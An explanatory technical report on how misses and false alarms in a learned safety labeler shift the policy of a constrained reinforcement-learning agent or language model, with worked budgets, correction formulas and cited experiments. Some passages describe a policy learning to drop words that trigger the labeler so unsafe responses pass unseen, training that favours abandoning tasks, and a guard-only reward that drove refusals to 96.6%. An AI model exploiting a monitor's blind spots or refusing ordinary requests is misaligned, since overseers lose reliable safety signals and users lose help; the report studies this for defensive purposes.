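# How errors in a learned safety labeler shape the policy of a constrained agent

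## A constrained agent and the model that labels its behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe behaviour. The agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under a limit.

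A programmer can write the cost function by hand for a simple simulator, but doing so for traffic is harder. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that a hand-written cost for a self-driving car would have to account for aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and everyone else on the road. Developers can instead train a model on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour and derive the cost from its output. This model, called a safety labeler, marks a state, action or output as safe or unsafe, or estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Learned models make mistakes, and the agent trains on these along with the correct labels.

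### The constrained problem

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Each step has a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). A discount factor γ slightly below one usually makes later steps count for less. Averaging the discounted totals over many trajectories gives the expected reward J_r(π) and the expected cost J_c(π).

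A constrained Markov decision process puts these parts together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and a budget d, the limit on expected cost. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents, and released a set of simulated robot tasks. The cost in those tasks is one when the robot does something unsafe, such as knocking a fragile vase, and zero otherwise. They preferred a constraint to a fixed penalty inside the reward because nobody can work out beforehand which penalty produces a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns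 unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A constraint sets the level directly, as a budget for the average total cost per episode. A later benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), usually sets this budget at 25, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode if each has a cost of one and nothing is discounted.

A policy that mostly behaves well but occasionally goes badly wrong may still keep its average cost within the budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) notes that costs often follow this pattern, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into trouble again soon. Stricter constraints exist, such as a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds some threshold, but a limit on the average is the usual choice.

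Ray and colleagues also considered the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function, since a badly designed cost function could produce an unsafe agent. They replied that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can be used to learn costs as well. That is true, but the cost then depends on a learned labeler, whose errors could also make the agent unsafe.

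Occupancy connects those errors to the policy. It measures how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

Here 1(…) equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, and the expectation E is over the policy's trajectories. The expected cost is then the sum of ρ(s, a) times c(s, a) over all pairs. If c records the actual unsafe behaviour, this sum is the policy's true cost. Replacing c with a labeler's estimate ĉ gives the labelled cost, which the training algorithm uses. Each wrong label is weighted by ρ(s, a), so it has no effect if the policy never takes that action in that state, and it counts every time the policy does. Because training changes the occupancy ρ, the weight of each wrong label changes as the policy learns.

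### One round of training

PPO-Lagrangian is the standard example of an algorithm for this problem. Ray and colleagues built it, and recent work such as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) still uses it. It starts from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single update, and adds a multiplier λ that weights cost in the training objective. One round runs as follows.

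1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories.
2. The labeler assigns a cost to each step of the batch.
3. The algorithm estimates how much better or worse than usual each action turned out. It does this once for reward and once for cost, with two separate networks that predict future totals. The results are the action's reward advantage A_r and its cost advantage A_c.
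4. PPO changes the policy so that actions with a high A_r − λA_c become more likely.
5. The multiplier moves to max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_c − d)), where Ĵ_c is the average labelled cost of the batch and α is a step size.

The formulas in steps 4 and 5 follow *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, the budget could be 25 and the step size 0.035, both among Safety-Gymnasium's settings. A batch with an average cost of 40 would then raise the multiplier by 0.035 × 15, or about 0.53, and the next policy update would penalise cost more heavily. A batch with an average cost of 20 would lower the multiplier by about 0.18.

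The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty on violations. The multiplier can overshoot, so training may swing between unsafe and overly cautious policies, and later variants add terms from control engineering to damp the swings. Enforcing the constraint also reduces reward. Across the 18 constrained tasks of Ray and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of unconstrained PPO's reward and incurred 2.6% of its excess cost. Those runs used the true cost. When a labeler is used in step 2, no later step checks its labels, so the multiplier falls whenever the labeled cost is under budget, even if the true cost is over it.

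Chirra and colleagues used this loop to train simulated robots with a learned cost. After each batch, their system shows unfamiliar trajectories to an evaluator, who marks each segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Every state gets its segment's label, and a classifier trains on these labels. PPO-Lagrangian then assigns a cost of one to any state that the classifier gives a less than 50% probability of being safe. On a task called Point Goal, where a small robot must reach targets without running into hazards, the cost budget was 40 and each segment was a single step. Training with the learned cost led to an average return of 24.65 at a cost of 35.08, close to the best run with the true cost, which reached 26.16 at 34.19.

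On Point Circle the evaluator labelled whole episodes, which makes harmless states look unsafe if they often occur in the same episodes as unsafe ones. The average return was 36.42, against 45.26 for the best run with the true cost. Part of that gap comes from comparing an average with a best run. The evaluator in all these experiments was a script that knew the true cost, so human evaluators would add their own errors.

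### The version for language models

For a language model, x is a prompt, y is a response, and the policy π(y | x) is the model itself. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies the constrained problem to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on rankings of helpfulness, and a cost model on separate rankings of harm and on safety labels. A response is labelled "safe" only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. Training then alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, much as with the robot.

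The objective has one further part, a KL term, which holds the policy near a reference model π_ref:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − λ c(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the weight of this term. Safe RLHF uses a frozen copy of the model from the start of each round as the reference, so the reference changes from one round to the next.

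*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives an exact solution to this problem for a fixed λ. Each response's probability under the best policy is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp((r − λc) / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Raising a response's net score, r − λc, by β multiplies its weight by about 2.7. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score.

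Developers can also fix λ beforehand, and a judge (a model that scores responses) then subtracts a penalty. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fix λ but apply the penalty only when the expected cost exceeds the budget. They prove that the best policy then exceeds the budget by at most ε, provided λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. The cost in the theorem is their classifier's output, so the guarantee covers the labelled cost but not the true cost.

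### Three places where a labeler can act

In the robot experiments and in Safe RLHF, the labeler supplies the cost in a constrained objective. A labeler can also supply some or all of the reward, with no budget or multiplier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen3Guard to train a small chat model, Qwen3-4B. Qwen3Guard is a guard classifier, a language model trained to label prompts and responses as safe, controversial or unsafe. In one run, the guard's label alone determined the reward, which was one for safe and zero for anything else.

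With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of safe responses rose from 64.7% to 100% according to WildGuard, a separate classifier. Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. This could have happened even if the guard made no mistakes, because a refusal is safe and the reward depended only on safety.

A second run rewarded helpfulness and capped the score at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard rated 98.1% of responses safe. A larger language model, judging the same trained system, rated 86.5% safe. The two labelers, neither of which is ground truth, differ by almost 12 points on how much unsafe behaviour remained.

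A reward can also use the guard's confidence instead of its verdict. *ThinkSafe* (2026) divides the guard's probability for the word "safe" by the sum of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". The policy then gets a higher reward for raising this ratio, even when the verdict stays the same.

A labeler can also be used at run time, in a shield, or safety filter, that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for a shield: ahead of the agent, where it offers a list of safe actions, or behind the agent, where it corrects unsafe choices. The shields in that paper are computed from a formal specification, whereas a shield built on a learned labeler lets through the unsafe actions that the labeler misses. One version of Qwen3Guard works at run time,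 checking a chat model's output token by token without retraining that model. When developers add a shield after training, an error in it lets through or blocks one action but doesn't change the policy, whereas an error in the cost or reward changes what the policy learns.

### Misses and false alarms

A labeler that gives a yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in two ways.

| | Labeler marks it unsafe | Labeler marks it safe |
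|---|---|---|
| **Truly unsafe** | correct detection | miss |
| **Truly safe** | false alarm | correct pass |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe behaviour that the labeler marks safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe behaviour that it marks unsafe. Subtracting both from 1 gives Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for an uninformative one.

Error rates are easy to confuse with error counts. If 100 of 10,000 actions are unsafe, a labeler with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 90 unsafe actions, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms. Most of the actions it flags are therefore harmless, even though its J is 0.85.

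Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on answer checkers, the programs and models that decide whether a language model has solved a problem correctly. Error terms there have the opposite meaning from the one they usually have in safety work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that the checker accepts, which in safety terms is a miss. Benchmarks for guard classifiers usually count harmful content as the positive class, so their "false positive" is a false alarm. The Qwen3Guard report uses both conventions: it calls safe prompts "positive" when it describes its training data, then scores the classifier on how well it finds harm.

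| Term in the source | Research on answer checkers | Guard classifiers scored on harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| "False positive" | wrong answer accepted: a miss | safe text flagged: a false alarm |
| "False negative" | correct answer rejected: a false alarm | harmful text passed: a miss |

Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that checked mathematics answers with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which correspond to misses and false alarms respectively. Li and colleagues use the term "Type II error" for a cost model wrongly showing that a policy is within its budget, which is the equivalent of a miss for a whole policy.

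### Random and systematic errors

Two labelers with the same error rates can err in very different patterns. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these patterns for answer checkers, and the distinction also applies to safety labelers. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the behaviour is truly safe. For example, a labeler that passes each unsafe action with a 20% chance makes random errors, and its miss rate stays at 20% however the policy changes.

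An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the behaviour. In an example Pandit and colleagues give from the Safe RLHF cost model, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that this can't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The human label for this response is safe, but the cost model scores it 0.80, on the unsafe side, which Pandit and colleagues attribute to the vocabulary. They chose their examples to support a rival cost model, so this one shows that the error exists but is weak evidence of how common it is. A policy can learn to avoid such a false alarm by dropping the words that trigger it.

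A trained classifier with fixed weights always gives the same input the same label, so its errors are not random. Modelling them as random is a reasonable approximation when they are so irregular that the policy finds no pattern to learn. When there is a pattern, the error rates change as the policy changes. Suppose a labeler catches every unsafe response that contains certain words and misses every one that doesn't. If 10% of a policy's unsafe responses lack those words, the miss rate is 10%. Training may then teach the policy to avoid the words while still producing some unsafe responses. Nearly all of those would lack the words, so the miss rate would be close to 100% even though the labeler hadn't changed.

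## How wrong labels shift the best policy under a budget

A policy's labelled cost differs from its true cost because of the labeler's misses and false alarms on the behaviour that policy produces, and a short calculation gives the exact difference.

### The cost identity

Let C(π) stand for the true cost of a policy π, and Ĉ(π) for its labelled cost. Suppose that the true cost c(s, a) and the label ĉ(s, a) are each zero or one. The difference c − ĉ is then +1 when the labeler misses an unsafe step, −1 when it raises a false alarm, and 0 when the label is right. Multiplying this difference by the occupancy ρ(s, a) and summing over all pairs of state and action gives

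C(π) = Ĉ(π) + M(π) − F(π).

Here M(π) is the unsafe behaviour that the labeler misses and F(π) is the safe behaviour that it flags, each weighted by how often the policy produces it. The identity holds for every policy and every pattern of errors, random or systematic. If training keeps the labelled cost at or below the budget d, the true cost is at most d + M(π) − F(π). For example, if a policy has a labelled cost of 5 per episode, with four missed unsafe steps and two false alarms, its true cost is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7.

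Misses and false alarms partly cancel when the labels are added up, so a labeler can get the total nearly right while getting many individual labels wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a language model that judged whether recommended items were in a catalogue. It gave 24 wrong verdicts, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which together changed the estimated rate by only 0.04.

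Training can undo such a cancellation when the labeler's errors are systematic. The multiplier penalises every flagged action, so the policy takes fewer of the safe actions that the labeler wrongly flags, and F(π) falls. Nothing discourages the unsafe actions that the labeler misses, so M(π) doesn't fall. The true cost is then higher at the same labelled cost.

Chirra and colleagues prove that their method never misses an unsafe state if the evaluator judges every segment correctly, the feedback covers every state, and the classifier fits the feedback perfectly. Under these ideal conditions, an unsafe state never occurs in a segment marked safe, so the classifier never labels one safe. The only remaining errors are false alarms on some of the safe states that share segments with unsafe ones. The labelled cost is therefore at least as high as the true cost, so any policy that keeps the labelled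 cost within budget also keeps the true cost within budget.

A trained network falls short of those conditions. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) ran the same method with a cost limit of 25. On a simulated robot task called PointCircle1, its average cost was only 1.6, and its reward was 41.9, compared with 46.6 for PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. Many false alarms would leave budget unused and reduce reward in this way. On another task, CarCircle1, the average cost was 33.8, with a standard deviation of 41.7. Misses could explain the excess, but PPO-Lagrangian also went over the limit on some tasks, even with the true cost.

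### Random errors over an episode

If the errors are random, two rates are enough to work out M(π) and F(π). Take an episode of H steps without discounting, and let a now stand for the false-alarm rate (no longer an action) and b for the miss rate. A policy with C unsafe steps per episode has H − C safe ones. The labeler catches (1 − b)C of the unsafe steps and flags a(H − C) of the safe ones, so

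Ĉ = (1 − b)C + a(H − C) = aH + (1 − a − b)C.

The factor 1 − a − b is Youden's index, J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relation for the share of items that a judge marks positive, and inverts it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For a constrained agent, a labelled budget d therefore allows a true cost of up to (d − aH) / J, provided J is above zero.

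Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the budget is 5. With a miss rate of 20% and no false alarms, the agent can take 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 unsafe steps on average before the labelled cost reaches 5. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, an episode with only safe steps has an average labelled cost of 2, and replacing a safe step with an unsafe one adds 0.8 - 0.02 = 0.78. The remaining 3 units of budget allow 3 / 0.78 = 3.85 unsafe steps, so the policy is more cautious than its developers asked for. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, even a perfectly safe policy has an average labelled cost of 6, so no policy is within budget.

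False alarms matter this much because safe steps greatly outnumber unsafe ones. In an episode with 5 unsafe steps and 95 safe ones, a 20% miss rate removes one unit of labelled cost, and a false-alarm rate of 1.05% adds it back.

Miss rates can be much higher than 20%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked conversations between customers and a transaction agent caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If it also caught that share of individual defects, a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on its false-alarm rate. This is a rough illustration, since the share of kinds caught can differ from the share of cases caught. With a miss rate of 80% and no false alarms, a budget of 5 would allow 25 unsafe steps.

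### How the best policy moves

The change in the allowed cost also changes what the agent does. *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) uses a known result about constrained Markov decision processes with one budget. When the budget limits the policy, the best policy takes a fixed action in every state except one, where it randomises between two actions. The probabilities of those two actions make the expected cost equal the budget, so they change when the cost estimate changes.

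Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes at the start of each 100-step trip. The careful route has no unsafe steps and earns a reward of 10. The risky route has 20 unsafe steps and earns 30. With correct labels and a budget that allows an average of 5 unsafe steps per trip, the best policy takes the risky route on a quarter of its trips.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Share of risky trips | True cost | Average reward |
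|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 5 | 15 |
| 0% | 20% | 31.25% | 6.25 | 16.25 |
| 2% | 20% | 19.2% | 3.85 | 13.85 |
| 6% | 20% | no policy is within budget | – | – |

The same errors would not change the policy if the budget were 30. Both routes would be within budget under both the true costs and the labels, so the robot would always take the risky one. Zhu and colleagues' theorem also distinguishes these two cases, with a small error in the estimated costs affecting the policy only when the constraint binds. They analyse the error in the estimated reward, but not whether the resulting policy stays within its budget. The errors they study also come from limited data and shrink as the data grow, whereas a labeler's bias does not shrink with more data.

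### Correcting the budget

A developer who knows both rates can correct for them by changing one number. The true cost is at most d exactly when the labelled cost is at most

d′ = aH + Jd.

With a 20% miss rate, the robot's corrected budget is 4 if there are no false alarms, 5.9 if the false-alarm rate is 2%, and 9.7 if it is 6%. At the 6% rate, false alarms on a perfectly safe policy already use 6 of the 9.7, so the budget is less loose than it looks.

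The closest published result comes from fairness research. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that must treat two groups alike, within some tolerance, when the records of group membership contain errors. In its model, a share α of the people recorded in one group belong to the other, and a share β of those recorded in the second belong to the first. The measured difference between the groups is then 1 − α − β times the true difference, so multiplying the tolerance by that factor is enough to correct for the errors. This correction has no term like aH, because the fairness constraint compares two groups and a constant added to both cancels. Both corrections depend on the constraint being an average, so a limit on the chance of a very bad episode would need a different one.

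In practice, developers have to estimate the rates from a calibration set, a sample of behaviour with both the labeler's verdicts and trusted human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the inverted formula, (Ĉ − aH) / J in this report's notation, gives an unbiased estimate of the true rate when a and b are known, and substitutes estimates when they aren't. Because the formula divides by J, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. At J = 0.2, an error of one unit in the labelled cost becomes an error of five in the true cost.

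The false-alarm rate, a, needs especially careful measurement. In the robot's case, an error of one percentage point in a shifts the corrected budget by 0.95 unsafe steps, while the same error in b shifts it by 0.05. Calibration sets are often too small to measure a precisely enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's false-alarm rate at 3.2% from three errors on 94 examples. A fourth error would have raised that estimate by 1.1 points, and a change of that size would move the robot's budget by a whole unsafe step. In the study of recommended items, one class had only three labelled examples in the film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative.

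The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same on new behaviour. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists this assumption as a limitation even for a fixed set of data, and a policy in training produces new behaviour every round. The judge of recommended items was wrong 2.3% of the time on the film catalogue, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon, so rates measured on the film catalogue would have been badly wrong on Amazon. If the misses are systematic, training can raise the miss rate after calibration.

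### Fixed penalties and adaptive multipliers

Wrong labels have a different effect on a fixed penalty than on a budget. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a fixed penalty for a simulated cleaner that can raise its score by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. Both count as costs, and the weight λ on them stays constant throughout training. If a labeler with random errors supplied the cost, the objective for expected reward R would be

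R − λĈ = R − λJ·C − λaH.

When all episodes have the same length, the last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The errors then matter only through J, which weakens the penalty. The robot earns 20 more on a risky trip than on a careful one but takes 20 more unsafe steps. With correct labels, a penalty of 1.1 per unsafe step is just enough to make the careful route better on every trip. With 2% false alarms and 20% misses, J is 0.78, and the extra penalty for a risky trip falls from 22 to about 17. The robot then takes the risky route every time, and its unsafe steps per trip rise from 0 to 20. Raising the penalty to 1.1 / 0.78 = 1.41 would restore the original choice.

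An adaptive multiplier makes that adjustment without an estimate of J, because it rises until the labelled cost meets the budget. With correct labels, the robot's multiplier settles at 1, where the two routes are equally good. With the same 2% false alarms and 20% misses, it settles at 1.28, which is 1 / J. The higher multiplier exactly cancels the weaker cost signal, but false alarms still use up 2 units of the budget, so the true cost still ends at 3.85.

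*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) explains that the multiplier's update is a form of integral control, which adds up the gap between a measurement and a target and keeps adjusting until the gap closes. A thermostat with integral control brings its thermometer's reading to the set temperature, so if the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the room stays two degrees too cold. The paper adds control terms to damp the swings and a method for making training insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost, but neither would remove a constant offset in the cost.

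The weaker signal matters early in training, before the multiplier has risen enough to compensate. *Safety-Gymnasium* notes that a low starting value for the multiplier delays the search for safe policies and that a low learning rate slows convergence. Misses have a similar effect. If a new policy takes 40 unsafe steps per episode and the budget is 5, the measured excess is 35 with correct labels. With a labeler that has a 20% miss rate and no false alarms, it is 27, so the multiplier rises more slowly, and it also must reach a higher value.

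With a false-alarm rate of 6%, the fixed penalty of 1.1 still leads the robot to take the risky route on every trip, while the adaptive multiplier leads it to the careful route. The multiplier keeps rising because the robot never gets within budget. Even the careful route has a labelled cost of 6 against a budget of 5, so at the step size of 0.035 used earlier, the multiplier grows by 0.035 every round. As it grows, reward counts for less and less in the policy update.

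### Episode length and zero budgets

If the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, the false-alarm term varies between policies. Over T steps it is aT, so each extra step adds λa to the expected penalty even when the step is safe. With a multiplier of 1.28 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a safe step must add more than about 0.026 in reward to be worth taking. Shorter episodes can also bring a policy back within budget. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, a perfectly safe policy exceeds a budget of 5 over 100 steps but meets it over 83. Training may therefore favour finishing a task quickly, abandoning it, or ending the episode by failing, if failure carries no separate penalty. This applies to fixed penalties as well as to adaptive multipliers.

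Limiting the average cost per step removes this effect, because random false alarms would then add the same amount, a, to every policy's labelled rate, regardless of episode length. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a constraint of this kind. With such a constraint, however, a policy can lower its rate by adding safe steps that achieve nothing.

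A budget of zero leaves no room for false alarms. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a zero budget a hard constraint because it rules out every action with a cost. Kwon and colleagues similarly define zero-violation policies as those with an expected cost of exactly zero, and prove that their added safety term doesn't change which of these policies earns the most reward. If a labeler with random false alarms supplied the cost, no policy would meet this definition. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a perfectly safe policy still has an expected labelled cost of 0.1 over 100 steps, so the multiplier would keep rising throughout training. Systematic false alarms can be less damaging, because a policy may find a route on which the labeler flags nothing.

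### Bounds for estimated and corrupted costs

Theorems about constrained learning often assume that the cost signal is right on average. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that each observed cost is the true cost plus zero-mean noise. One of their algorithms never breaks the constraint, with high probability. It starts from a policy known to be safe, estimates each action's cost from past observations, and adds a safety margin that shrinks as observations accumulate.

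Wrong labels violate the assumption that the average label converges to the true cost. On a safe step, the average converges to the false-alarm rate a instead of zero, and on an unsafe step it converges to 1 − b instead of one, where b is the miss rate. With a 20% miss rate, the estimated cost of an unsafe step converges to 0.8, and more data only narrows the margin around this wrong value. The guarantee would then apply to the labelled cost, not the true cost.

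False alarms also weaken the bounds on reward. The leading term of the bound on how much reward this algorithm loses while learning is inversely proportional to the slack, the amount by which the known safe policy is under budget. With a budget of 5 over 100 steps, a perfectly safe policy has a slack of 5. A false-alarm rate of 2% reduces the labelled slack to 3, and a rate of 4% reduces it to 1, which makes the leading term five times as large as it would be without false alarms.

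Slack also bounds the best multiplier, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) proves is at most 1 / (slack × (1 − γ)). The paper's algorithm caps the multiplier at twice that bound. A developer who calculates such a cap from the true slack may set it too low to enforce the budget on noisy labels.

A constant bias in the labels has the same effect as a wrong budget. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) splits the total violation over K episodes into estimation error, optimisation error and any deliberate change to the budget. Loosening the budget by τ adds Kτ to the bound. With a 20% miss rate and no false alarms, a budget of 5 unsafe steps per episode becomes 6.25, so τ is 1.25 and the excess is 1,250 unsafe steps after 1,000 episodes and 12,500 after 10,000. The violation from estimation error grows only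 with the square root of K, so its average per episode shrinks, while the excess from wrong labels stays at 1.25 per episode.

Some algorithms can handle costs that change during training. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves that the total violation over T episodes is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when an adversary chooses the costs. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of order √T plus the total corruption. Corruption is the distance between an episode's average costs and the fixed set of costs that best fits all the episodes, summed over episodes.

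This definition of corruption measures how much the labels change across episodes, not how accurate they are. A labeler that makes the same mistakes in every episode has zero corruption, because its own labels are the best-fitting fixed set. The theorem then guarantees that any violation of the labelled budget is small. If corruption meant distance from the true cost, the same mistakes would add up in proportion to T, and the bound would allow a constant excess in every episode. Retraining the labeler partway through counts as corruption even if the new labels are better.

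Yue and colleagues prove that, for any given policy, the error in estimated cost is at most the largest cost error on any single state and action, divided by 1 − γ. This bound is almost uninformative for yes-or-no labels, because one wrong label anywhere makes the largest error one. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then 100, which is also the highest discounted cost any policy could have. They also prove a finer version that weights each error by how often the policy reaches that state and action, as the cost identity does. This version ignores the sign of the errors, so misses and false alarms add up instead of cancelling.

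### Training with deliberately wrong labels

Some experiments deliberately exclude labeler error. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), for example, takes its labels from the benchmark's own cost function so that label errors can't confound the results. Low and colleagues instead added errors to the labels used by their method, TraCeS. The method learns from labels for whether a trajectory has so far stayed within a limit that the agent doesn't know. It spreads these labels over individual steps to produce a cost, then trains the policy with PPO-Lagrangian. They randomly flipped up to 20% of the labels, in both directions, on four simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25.

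| Task | Reward, no flips | Reward, 20% flipped | Cost, no flips | Cost, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522 | 2,346 | 16.3 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 1,426 | 1,310 | 18.0 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 494 | 310 | 23.0 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 566 | 457 | 21.4 | 27.4 |

The random-error formula would predict this loss of reward. TraCeS requires an estimated 90% of trajectories to be acceptable. When 20% of the verdicts are wrong, an estimator that fits them well gives even a perfectly safe trajectory only an 80% chance of being acceptable, so no policy meets the requirement and the multiplier keeps rising. Low and colleagues instead attribute the loss to noise making the predictions more variable, which makes their approximation of the constraint stricter. Both mechanisms would make the policy more cautious.

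Neither explains the result on Hopper, where the cost rose to almost twice the limit. It was already 33.9 with 5% of the verdicts flipped, although Low and colleagues describe the method as robust at that level. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55.2 when 20% were flipped, so the averages are imprecise. One possible explanation is that the labeler's errors weren't random, even though the flips were. The estimator was trained on only 1,000 labelled trajectories, and a network that fits some of the wrong verdicts will repeat those mistakes on similar behaviour.

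## The view that labelling errors mostly slow learning

When Low and colleagues flipped a fifth of their safety verdicts, three of the four simulated robots still finished near or under the cost limit. Results like these support the optimistic view that random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction, so the agent learns the same behaviour more slowly. A developer with a mediocre labeler could then train for longer, or use the known error rates to correct the labels. Most of the evidence comes from research on answer checkers, where accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a miss and rejecting a right one to a false alarm.

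### Correcting labels when the error rates are known

The theory began with classifiers. Angluin and Laird proved in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988) that an algorithm can still learn to classify when every training label has the same probability of being randomly flipped, as long as that probability is below one half. Natarajan and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), allowed a different flip probability for each of the two classes. If both probabilities are known, their corrected loss (the number that training minimises) equals, on average, the loss computed from the correct labels.

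For a cost of zero or one, the correction follows from two equations. As before, a is the false-alarm rate, b is the miss rate and the errors are random. Give every flagged step a cost of u and every passed step a cost of v. Unsafe steps should then average one and safe steps zero:

(1 − b)u + bv = 1

au + (1 − a)v = 0

The solution is u = (1 − a) / J and v = −a / J. With a false-alarm rate a of 2% and a miss rate b of 20%, J is 0.78, so a flagged step has a cost of 1.256 and a passed step has a cost of −0.026. The average cost of an unsafe step is then 0.8 × 1.256 − 0.2 × 0.026, or 1 after rounding, and the average for a safe step is 0. A classifier's loss needs similar weighting. If ℓ₁ is the loss for the label "unsafe" and ℓ₀ the loss for "safe", the corrected loss for a flagged example is ((1 − a)ℓ₁ − bℓ₀) / J.

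Wang, Liu and Li (2020) applied this correction to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. They replaced each observed reward with a surrogate, using the formula above with the two possible rewards in place of the two losses, and proved that Q-learning still converges to the best policy. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. For a constrained agent, correcting every label has the same average effect as correcting the budget.

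A programmer can easily remove the small negative cost of a passed step by clipping costs at zero. A safe step then has an average cost of 0.02 × 1.256, or about 0.025, instead of zero. Over 100 safe steps, this adds 2.5 to the labelled cost, half of a budget of 5.

The correction increases variance. The corrected cost equals (ĉ − a) / J, so its variance is the variance of the label divided by J². If both error rates are 10%, J is 0.8 and the variance on any one step is 0.09 / 0.64, or 0.14. If both are 40%, J is 0.2 and the variance is 0.24 / 0.04, or 6. Estimating the cost of an action with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 14 labels in the first case and 600 in the second. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples that also grows as 1 / J², so it is four times as large at J = 0.5 as with perfect labels, and 25 times at J = 0.2.

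Correcting the rewards produced large gains in their experiments. In CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright and the top score is 200, a deep Q-network trained at a noise weight of 0.7 scored 17.2 with uncorrected rewards and 185.8 with corrected ones. Slow learning may not fully explain the low score. Every true reward in this game is +1 and every wrong one is −1, so if 70% are wrong, an average step earns −0.4 and the best policy under those rewards is to drop the pole at once. This is an extreme case of the episode-length effect from the previous section.

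On five Atari video games at a noise weight of 0.3, the correction raised PPO's scores by an average of 120% with known error rates and 81% with estimated ones, but with estimated rates the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates by collecting several rewards for the same state and action and treating the majority as the truth. This works when the errors in those rewards are independent. A trained labeler with fixed weights gives the same label every time, so the majority would always match that label, even when it is wrong, and both estimated error rates would be zero. Its developers need to estimate the rates from a calibration set instead.

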